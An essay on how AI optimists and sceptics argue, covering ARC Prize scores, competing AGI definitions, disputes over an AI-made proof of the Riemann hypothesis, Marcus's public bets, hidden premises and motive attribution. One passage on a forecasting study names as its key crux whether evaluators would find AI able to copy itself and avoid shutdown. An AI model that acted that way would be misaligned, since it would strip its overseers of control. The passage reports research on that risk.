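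Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. An optimist can quote the 100% scored with the adapter, while a sceptic can quote 81% for the same test on the same day. The adapter is better for comparing models with people, because human players remember their thoughts between moves. The standard setup is still useful for comparing companies, since it treats every model alike. ARC Prize handled the disputed rule honestly by publishing both figures and explaining what each setup did.

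ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% before anyone had reached it. Four teams passed it in 2026, and the winning score was 91.25%, up from 24% the year before. The competitors had to run their programs offline with limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard with a compressed, freely available model. Several agents wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another checked their answers. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the same entrant's agents kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out.

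When the earlier versions of ARC were beaten, The Decoder argued that companies will work at any test with a prize until they reach the target score, and that their success doesn't show that a machine thinks like a person. That is true of most tests, and it is a good reason not to treat an ARC score as a measure of general intelligence. But the final tasks were private, so the companies had to get good at this kind of puzzle and couldn't just learn the answers. The article also says that current models fail basic tasks, and sceptics who make that argument should give examples.

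ARC Prize has released one version of its test after another, but the first two changes don't look like moving the goalposts. It showed sample games from the third version in the summer of 2025, when AI was still far from beating the second, and it explained with each new version what the previous one had left out. Chollet has also said he would stop when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

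The fourth version, due in early 2027, is harder to judge. ARC Prize wants it to measure the "invention gap" with tasks that need new ideas. If ordinary volunteers can do them, the series will have kept to its own rule. If only unusually inventive people can, ARC Prize will have changed what it measures at about the time machines caught up with everyone else.

### Artificial general intelligence

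The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and it spread in the 2000s as a contrast with programs that did one thing, such as filtering spam. In an argument that gus1365199 quotes, the policy researcher Helen Toner says that it worked better then. People could point vaguely towards something distant and far more capable. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the word no longer picks out a direction. Four definitions show the spread:

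| Source | What counts as AGI | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Nobody has shown it |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Shown for some small games |
| Marcus, 2022 | Flexible and general, with human resourcefulness and reliability | Reliability is the weak point |
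| Microsoft and OpenAI, as reported in 2024 | Able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Not reached |

A speaker who switches definitions of AGI can announce it or deny it without any change in the machines. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it stressed the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. That score doesn't show whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI. EconoTimes reported in October that the company had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of tasks from real occupations.

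Under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any such declaration, and that Microsoft would keep rights to later models through 2032. They made the change before any declaration, and it prevents either company from changing the standard alone. But the panel could still disagree about the charter's wording, because "most" work could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of what employers pay in wages. AI could meet one of these standards years before the others.

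A Scientific American writer has a friend who thinks AI already has humanlike intelligence, because most people from 1995 would say so if they saw it. They probably would, at first. In 1995, anyone who could discuss science fluently, draft a will and translate speech could also be trusted to book a plumber, so they would assume the machine could too. After a week of giving it errands, they might partly change their minds, as people stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence after 1997. If so, they would have learned that conversation was a less reliable test than they thought. But the friend is right that someone who said in 1995 that such conversation would prove intelligence should now either accept that the machine is intelligent or explain why the test was wrong.

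### What counts as a proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis set off a dispute in 2026 over what counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable. They say mathematicians value proofs because readers can check them personally instead of taking someone's word for it. Textbook proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but people can understand them and so can find the faults. Many mathematicians treat formal proofs, which spell out every step for a computer, as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of machine-made formal proofs is a reason to look for a new ideal.

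The rival standard is the definition of proof that David Hilbert set out about a century ago, which Nesterov (2026) gives in *Can AI truly prove anything?* A proof is a list of formal statements in which each one is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier ones, some statement A and the statement that A implies it. The theorem is the last item on the list. This definition doesn't require anyone to understand the proof. The Lean proof essentially meets this standard, which mathematicians had settled long before AI.

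De Toffoli and Duede published their objection after the result, but the objection was not new. After Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a computer check too long for anyone to follow, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that they had changed what "proof" means. De Toffoli had also made shareability part of her account of mathematical justification in 2021.

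They also say that formal checking can show that a theorem is true without showing why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett downloaded the formal proofs that OpenAI released in October and checked them on his own computer, but he says he didn't understand any of them. He didn't have to take anyone's word that they were consistent, which is part of what De Toffoli and Duede want from a proof, but he learned no mathematics.

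A machine could also pass their test by producing a version that people can follow. The Riemann proof is unreadably long partly by Levent Alpöge's choice. Landymore reports that Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof and later said he bet most of it was unnecessary.

The argument struggles on the question about people. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and very few people have ever understood all of it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians trust one another outside their own specialities. If that trust is enough for a human proof, they need to explain why independent programs that check every line are not enough for this one. The need for understanding is a good reason to want more than the Lean code, but it is not a reason to doubt the theorem, and "empty triumph" is a stronger claim than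 their argument supports.

Terence Tao made a similar point in a lecture that summer, before the Riemann proof, without redefining anything. He wanted mathematicians to give less credit for being first with a proof and more for digesting it, until a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". He could argue for this without denying that a machine had proved anything. The mathematician Kit Yates took the opposite view from De Toffoli and Duede. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in mathematics. One proof, guided for months by a mathematician, is weak evidence for such a broad claim, though the hundreds of results in October strengthen it.

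A colleague of Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, said at a party that AI can't be creative because no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström complained that goalpost moving had never been so "intense and frantic". In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) replies that a machine can't currently meet this standard, almost by definition, because a question becomes famous only after mathematicians have struggled with it for years, and AI had been doing independent research for less than a year.

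Häggström is right about his colleague. The new standard appeared within a week of a machine meeting the old one, no machine could yet pass it, and nearly every mathematician in history would fail it. But a fair version of the complaint could be tested within a month. Mathematicians could read new questions from models and from other mathematicians, with the names removed, and say which they would most like to work on.

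### Marcus's lists

Gary Marcus has done what sceptics rarely do and written his standards down years ahead. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things, and Musk would win if it could do at least three:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
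- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from instructions in plain English
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Others raised the stake to $500,000 within a week, but Musk never took the bet. In 2024, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered another bet, against Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. He admitted that AI might do a few of the things he listed by then, but doubted that it would do all of them. Musk didn't take that bet either.

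Marcus did change the 2022 terms once. In June 2024 he added that a single system must do three of the tasks, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". He marked the addition, dated it and gave a reason that fits his original letter, in which he had said the point was generality. But he also made the bet harder for himself to lose two years after offering it, while AI was improving. If Musk had accepted in 2022, he could fairly have refused the new clause.

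Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks, leaving out anything that needs a robot. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide. The tasks stood as follows in December 2026:

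1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions. This is probably within reach. In early 2024 Google showed Gemini answering questions about a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton. That film was a century old, though, so the model could have read about it, and nobody has agreed how to test for laughing in the right places.
2. Answer questions about new novels reliably. Models can take in a whole novel at once. In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues gave them pairs of claims about recent novels, one true and one false, and the best model judged both correctly only 56% of the time. Newer models should do much better, but the judges will have to decide what "reliably" means.
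3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, with no obvious inventions. Models write them fluently and still make up facts. People with few sources about them are the hard cases.
4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours. The results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence for small, turn-based games. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed*, but the internet is full of guides to that game. Fast three-dimensional games are a further step.
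5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. Judges have repeatedly penalised lawyers for filing cases that a chatbot made up. Those lawyers hadn't checked, however, and a system that looks up every citation could plausibly pass.
6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Nicholas Carlini's agents wrote a compiler ten times that long, with known faults and with tests that he had arranged. "Bug-free" is the obstacle.
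7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer, with little or no human help. No AI has done this to the satisfaction of critics.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms. The position is the same.
9. Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" discoveries with little or no human help. The mathematics of 2026 is the best candidate, but there is no Nobel prize for mathematics, and people argue over how much help the machines had. De Toffoli and Duede mention a heated dispute about exactly that after OpenAI's proof on the Navier-Stokes equations in September.
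10. Turn proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check. This looks closest to done. In September 2025 an agent called Gauss did it for a strong form of the prime number theorem in three weeks, working from a plan that people had written. No one has yet run the trial that the bet requires.

If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs AI to complete all eight of the other tasks. Staking $20,000 against $2,000 makes sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. If the ten tasks were independent, that would require about an 89% chance of success on each. In early 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of the five tasks from 2022 before 2030. Films, novels and proofs would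 be enough to pass that threshold, and general-purpose models are close on all three.

Setting the terms early exposed problems while both sides could still fix them. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected that the proof task was badly framed, since a paper may depend on hundreds of others that nobody has formalised. Marcus and Brundage published an easier version, which requires success on 20 papers from different fields that rely only on results already in the formal libraries. They made this change three years before the deadline and explained why. They also told the judges not to fail a task just because nobody had attempted it, and set a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task.

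Setting terms early doesn't make their wording precise, and the terms can hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A reader of Marcus's 2022 letter objected that hardly anybody could cook well in an unfamiliar kitchen or write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. The reader had a point about the code, since professional programmers expect bugs in programs of that size. But anyone could see this flaw in 2022 and decline the bet because of it.

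The lists also recorded what people thought was hard. Marcus ordered the 2022 tasks from the easiest for most humans to the one needing the most expertise. Machines have come closest to doing the last, formalising proofs, and look furthest from doing the middle one, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Without the list, people could easily misremember having expected this.

They also protect Marcus. When he stressed in November 2026 that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, he was applying a condition, "little or no human involvement", that he had put in writing almost two years before. Without that record, he could have looked like a sceptic inventing a new condition to get round an awkward success.

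## Arguments about the opponent: hidden premises and motives

Marcus put his condition in writing. Most people in these disputes have written nothing down, so their opponents state their assumptions for them. An optimist tells a sceptic, "You think brains are magic." The sceptic answers, "You think intelligence is a single scale," or "You assume the trend must continue." All of these have the form "your view secretly assumes X".

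Supplying a missing premise is legitimate analysis, because nearly every argument leaves something out. It becomes a trick when the critic supplies whichever premise is easiest to refute. An attribution is fair if it meets three conditions:

1. The argument needs the premise. If the premise were false, the conclusion would no longer follow.
2. No weaker premise would do the same work.
3. The opponent accepts the premise, or can say why the argument doesn't need it.

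Somebody who says that a café must be shut because its lights are off needs to assume only that this café usually has its lights on when it is open. A critic who replies "so you think every open café has its lights on" can refute that broader claim by finding a café that uses candles, but that café is no evidence against the speaker's assumption.

The search for a weaker premise should stop before it reaches "if the lights are off, the café is shut", which would complete the argument but explain nothing. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who studied how people settle disagreements by arguing, called this kind of premise the "logical minimum". They preferred to look for the most informative premise the speaker would plausibly stand by.

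An opponent's denial of a hidden premise doesn't settle the matter either. People rely on assumptions they haven't noticed, and a denial alone doesn't fill the gap in the argument. But if the opponent fills it with a different premise, the critic has to address that premise.

### Three common accusations

A May 2026 Hacker News discussion, *To the “LLMs just interpolate their training data” crowd*, included a version of the "you think brains are magic" argument. One commenter argued that abstraction arises from neurons, which are part of reality, and that denying this requires "some form of dualism", the belief that minds are something more than matter. The charge is fair against someone who says no machine could ever think, but not against someone who says language models can't do original mathematics, because that person only needs to claim that this kind of machine lacks something brains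 have.

Another commenter openly stated the premise that language models only rearrange what they have, while creativity is more than rearrangement. The commenter concluded that a language model was unlikely to invent the new kind of mathematics that many people thought the Riemann hypothesis needed. Six months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. The commenter could keep the premise by saying that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics after all, or that Alpöge supplied it. Either reply changes the original argument, and because the commenter stated the premise, readers can see exactly what changed.

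The accusation "You think intelligence is a single scale" fits some optimistic arguments. Abram Demski, for example, rated models on a single scale from elementary school to graduate school. When Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objected that a similar graph was right on some dimensions and wrong on others, Demski agreed. But Demski also borrowed an argument from *AI 2027* that doesn't depend on a single scale. In that argument, AI only has to keep improving at the skills that speed up AI research, and better research can then fix the skills that lag behind.

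The accusation that forecasters assume a trend must continue fits some of them, such as Ray Kurzweil, but not others, such as Nick Bostrom. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) separates writers who think AI will inevitably transform society from those who think it probably will. Kurzweil is in the first group. He accepts that each technology levels off, but says a faster-improving one always replaces it, and he traces this law back to the Big Bang. Bostrom is in the second group. He wrote in 2009 that the transformation depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that both were likely but not guaranteed.

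Fisher and Severini do suspect that some of the stronger belief seeps into Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. That is an attribution of a hidden premise too, and it needs the same test, which is whether the book's argument would fail without the belief. (The historian Henry Adams is a good warning to everyone in this argument. Starting from the growth of coal mining, he predicted in the 1900s that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.)

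### A reconstruction worked through

Benson-Tilsen's 2025 debate with Demski contains the most careful attempt to supply an opponent's missing premise. Benson-Tilsen couldn't see how the evidence led to Demski's even odds of self-improving AI by 2029, so he wrote out the argument he thought he was hearing:

1. AI systems are newly doing lots of tasks.
2. They may do much worse on truly novel or creative tasks.
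3. Even so, current research will very soon produce systems that succeed at those tasks too.

He called this an enthymeme and offered several premises that might complete it:

- **The trend.** The tasks AI can do have been getting more novel and creative, and this will continue.
- **The assistant.** Today's systems aren't very creative, but they don't need to be. They can help human researchers build creative AI within a couple of years.
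- **No gap.** Step 2 is wrong, and today's systems are already fully creative.

The argument needs one of these premises or something like them, but no particular one, so Benson-Tilsen listed alternatives and asked instead of assuming one. He also wrote that many people who expect AI soon hold a cruder view, that there is no such thing as true creativity. That view would have been easier to argue against, but he said he didn't think Demski held it.

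Demski accepted that models were improving and that they could help as research assistants. He said models were "a little bit creative, rather than zero creative", and that bigger models and better training would make them more so. He still saw a gap, since he agreed that the models of the time did badly on novel work. He argued that AI research had long had too few people to build and test ideas. A professor might have an idea that takes generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI could do the building in weeks, researchers could try every untested idea and learn from the results.

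Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI would speed up research but thought it unlikely to more than double the speed of the research that matters. He said most scientists never have the kind of idea needed, and extra free time doesn't produce one. He compared extrapolating from current systems to seeing carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that a horse-drawn carriage would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that strong, but only after people invented several other things.

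Demski also found a gap in Benson-Tilsen's own reasoning. He asked whether comparing silicon to piles of steel would also show that bridges were far off in a world full of people trying to build them. Benson-Tilsen conceded that builders make a bridge much more likely. But he said you still need to know what building the first bridge requires, and ideally to have seen a working model of its main parts, to predict that they will finish within a few years.

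The exercise lowered Demski's forecast from about 50% to "something like 30%". He noticed that major changes in training method had come only about once every two years, which left time for one or two more before the money for ever-larger training runs ran short. He also said he would give no more than 10% by mid-2030 if scaling up were the only change, so most of his confidence rested on new ideas arriving in time. Benson-Tilsen still couldn't see how to get to 30%. He said he couldn't pass an ideological Turing test on it, meaning that he couldn't explain Demski's view well enough to be taken for someone who held it.

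### Which premise held up

Later events have supported the trend most clearly. In February 2026, in a challenge called First Proof, a group of mathematicians gave AI systems ten research-level questions that they hoped would require some originality. AI solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that after another result that spring, one mathematician said it showed AI "capable of having original ingenious ideas". The October papers and the Riemann proof followed.

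Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) made a reasonable sceptical case in August, arguing that AI's results were generally either counterexamples or known techniques applied to problems where experts hadn't thought of using them. The first part of that claim has held up poorly, since counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the results in October. The second part is harder to dismiss, because most of the October results whose methods people have studied do combine existing tools.

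The assistant premise is half supported. AI now writes much of the leading companies' code, and METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. That speedup is close to the limit Benson-Tilsen had set, but he had explicitly excluded how fast the companies did what they were already doing. The rest of the premise, that this help would lead to truly creative AI within "a couple years" of mid-2025, is still open. The idea that there was no gap held up worst, since the models of 2025 mostly failed at original mathematics.

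Demski's conclusion is open until the end of 2029. Benson-Tilsen also predicted that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't invent, on their own, many mathematical concepts as interesting as those people invent, do insightful science on their own, or match contemporary models after training on 300 times less data. (He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000.) The proofs of 2026 are some evidence against the prediction about science, if mathematics counts as science and if someone other than the model may choose the question. They provide little evidence about the other two predictions.

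A simpler way to deal with hidden premises is to say in advance what would change one's mind, as a sceptical commenter under the debate did. He thought the real weakness of language models was acting over long periods, and said he would change his mind if they could handle realistic software tasks that take people 8 to 16 hours. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.6 got there in February 2026. He conceded a bet he had made with Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, and wrote that he now thought very short timelines more likely than not. He could have argued that his condition wasn't strictly met, since METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

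### What the *AI 2027* forecasters had said

Journalists have repeatedly described *AI 2027* as assuming that AI would certainly take over most human work in 2027, a premise its authors reject. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), for example, presented it as a forecast that AI agents would outdo people at nearly everything within two years.

In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. His group, the AI Futures Project, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the articles wrongly implied it had been confident about 2027. It also objected that they compared its old most likely year with its new median, the date by which it gives the forecast event a 50% chance of having happened, and that they credited Kokotajlo with dates from a website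 that was showing his colleague Eli Lifland's assumptions.

The comparison of a most likely year with a median exaggerated how far he had moved. Here are the two men's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as the top experts at nearly all mental work:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
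| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a bare year is counted as its midpoint, Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years after publication, or three and a half if measured from 2027. Lifland has not always believed in short timelines. The table gives his median in 2021 as 2060, and he says he had discounted people in AI safety as biased towards early dates.

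The group accepted part of the blame for not prominently reporting its old medians or its new most likely year, and it changed the website and the scenario's foreword. Kokotajlo has said that they considered moving the story back a year when his median moved, but decided that rewriting it would take too long. Putting a year in a scenario's title encourages the misreading. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote what seemed most likely on the main points, then had to fill in many details they knew were individually unlikely, such as the AI's goals.

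The scenario's argument doesn't need the premise attributed to it. Its practical message is that governments should prepare for very powerful AI soon. That message only requires 2027 to be a serious possibility, so showing that 2027 isn't certain doesn't refute it.

### Looking for the disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor, of *AI as Normal Technology*, have had the same trouble. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes six theses to them, including that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Other readers take them to mean that AI will always be a mere tool. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* corrected this, noting that Narayanan thinks general AI will take longer than others expect and will come only after long use in the real world. Narayanan had also said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked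 out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his mind. Nobody has clearly shown one, and the August check on whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party was inconclusive.

The two groups then tried to state their differences jointly. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. Carlini drafted a joint statement listing eleven points of agreement, which they and their co-authors published in *Asterisk* that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

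Each side granted something that its critics say it denies. The *AI 2027* group agreed that AI would be a broadly normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people and faster. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if anyone built and deployed such a system in the next decade, things would not be normal at all. They think a laboratory can't produce one without feedback from the real world, which takes time. So the two sides differ over whether AI can reach strong AGI by automating its own research.

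Their shared forecasts have had mixed results. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would beat experts on most existing benchmarks, perhaps even the third ARC-AGI test, and by December 2026 that looked like a good forecast. They also agreed that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year, OpenAI's model had proved hundreds of new theorems, though people had chosen the problems.

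Whether that counts depends on whether mathematics is science and whether choosing the problem is part of the discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) is more favourable to the forecast. In August it found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and discovery in mathematics somewhat, but that the search for better solutions to optimisation problems had not clearly sped up. It could count only public discoveries. Agreement between opponents is some evidence that they are right, because they have different biases, though they can still make the same mistake.

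The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more formal search for disagreements about AI's danger rather than its speed. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read, argued and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse.

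The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six people in the worried group who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public gave to AI after GPT-4, not to the arguments. The question expected to narrow the gap most was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

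There is a mathematical reason for this. People can expect a question to bring them together only if they also disagree about its answer, and these two groups mostly expected a similar next few years. Suppose a worrier at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both give some event a 20% chance. If it happens, the worrier goes to 45% and the sceptic to 3.4%, a gap of 41.6 points. If it doesn't, they go to 20% and 0.4%, a gap of 19.6 points. The average gap, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 24 points, the same as before.

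The study also undermines some common explanations of the sceptics' position. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the sceptics disagreed. The sceptics also didn't think powerful AI was impossible. Their median forecast gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group's median was 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived.

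The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed and partly recruited through the funder's contacts, so it can't show how common these views are. Such studies often don't change participants' minds, though. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents, in which only about 34% said they had changed their beliefs.

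### Motives

The other way to argue about an opponent is to attribute their claims to a motive. People say that company leaders predict powerful AI to sell shares, that sceptics are protecting their status, and that those who warn of danger want regulation that shuts out their rivals. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 called some of those who warn about AI "self-interested opportunists" hoping for a cartel of government-approved companies.

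A speaker's motive has no bearing on whether an argument is valid. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, the conclusion is true even if the speaker is dishonest or has a financial stake in it. Motives matter when the speaker asks for trust, because the listener then has to judge how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a company is close to a breakthrough. Its chief executive would announce one 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't, so the announcement should raise your estimate to only about 27%. The same claim from an outsider who would make it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't should raise your estimate to 60%. If the chief executive instead admits that no breakthrough is near, your estimate should fall to about 6%, because chief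 executives seldom admit this.

Some accusations of motive can be made whatever the opponent says. If a company says its model is dangerous, critics call that an advertisement for the model's power, and if the company says the model is safe, they call that an advertisement too. An accusation that would be made in either case doesn't help anyone decide whether the model is safe.

Belief in AI can also come before the financial interest, since people who expect AI to change everything have a good reason to join AI companies and buy their shares. Kokotajlo's median was already 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022, and it was 2027 in January 2025, after he had left. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI, which is hard to explain as marketing for Google. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress that outsiders often treat talk of AGI as a "marketing ploy"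 while the companies' own scientists and engineers pursue it seriously.

Some writers also question sceptics' motives. Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence helps solve mathematical problems that have remained open for decades* says that detractors use words such as "creativity" to affirm human superiority over machines. It adds that we would probably call a person creative for connecting distant fields as AI does. Sceptics can answer the second point, but the first is only a guess about their motives. Writers on every side have a stake in being right. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, according to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, but that is no reason to reject their account of factory electrification.

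A large company might well favour a regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors, and the regulation might still be a good one. The way to find out is to read the regulation and see who would have to comply.

### The records of people with and without a stake

People with a stake in AI tend to err in one direction, but their claims have not failed so much more often than other people's that a stake makes them worthless. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic. People with less to gain were too pessimistic, sometimes by a wider margin. The researchers surveyed in 2024, for example, were too pessimistic about AI's mathematics by nearly thirty years. A stake is a reason to move a company's predicted date later, but not to assume that an academic's date is right.

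Motive is also a poor guide to individual claims. OpenAI had the same reason to boast in October 2025, when Weil announced solutions to ten Erdős problems, and in the summer of 2026, when it announced ten new results from Astra. The first claim collapsed within days and the second held up, so readers who judged both by motive would have been wrong about one of them. Scott, in *AI Astra proved a 1999 math problem in Lean*, attributes the different outcomes to the fact that anyone could check the Astra proofs by computer.

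Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027 can't be checked that way yet. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance, but credited the company for making a prediction that could be proved wrong. The post dealt with Anthropic's commercial interests in the most useful way, by defining "powerful AI" more precisely and working out what would have to happen before the deadline.

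Testimony is most persuasive when it goes against the speaker's own interest. The mathematician Daniel Litt has spent years pushing back against AI hype. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. Litt bet that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to produce, on its own and at a cost comparable to human experts, papers as good as the best few of 2025. He offered odds of three to one, which makes sense only if he was at least 75% sure. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (February 2026) quoted him as saying that he now expected to lose.
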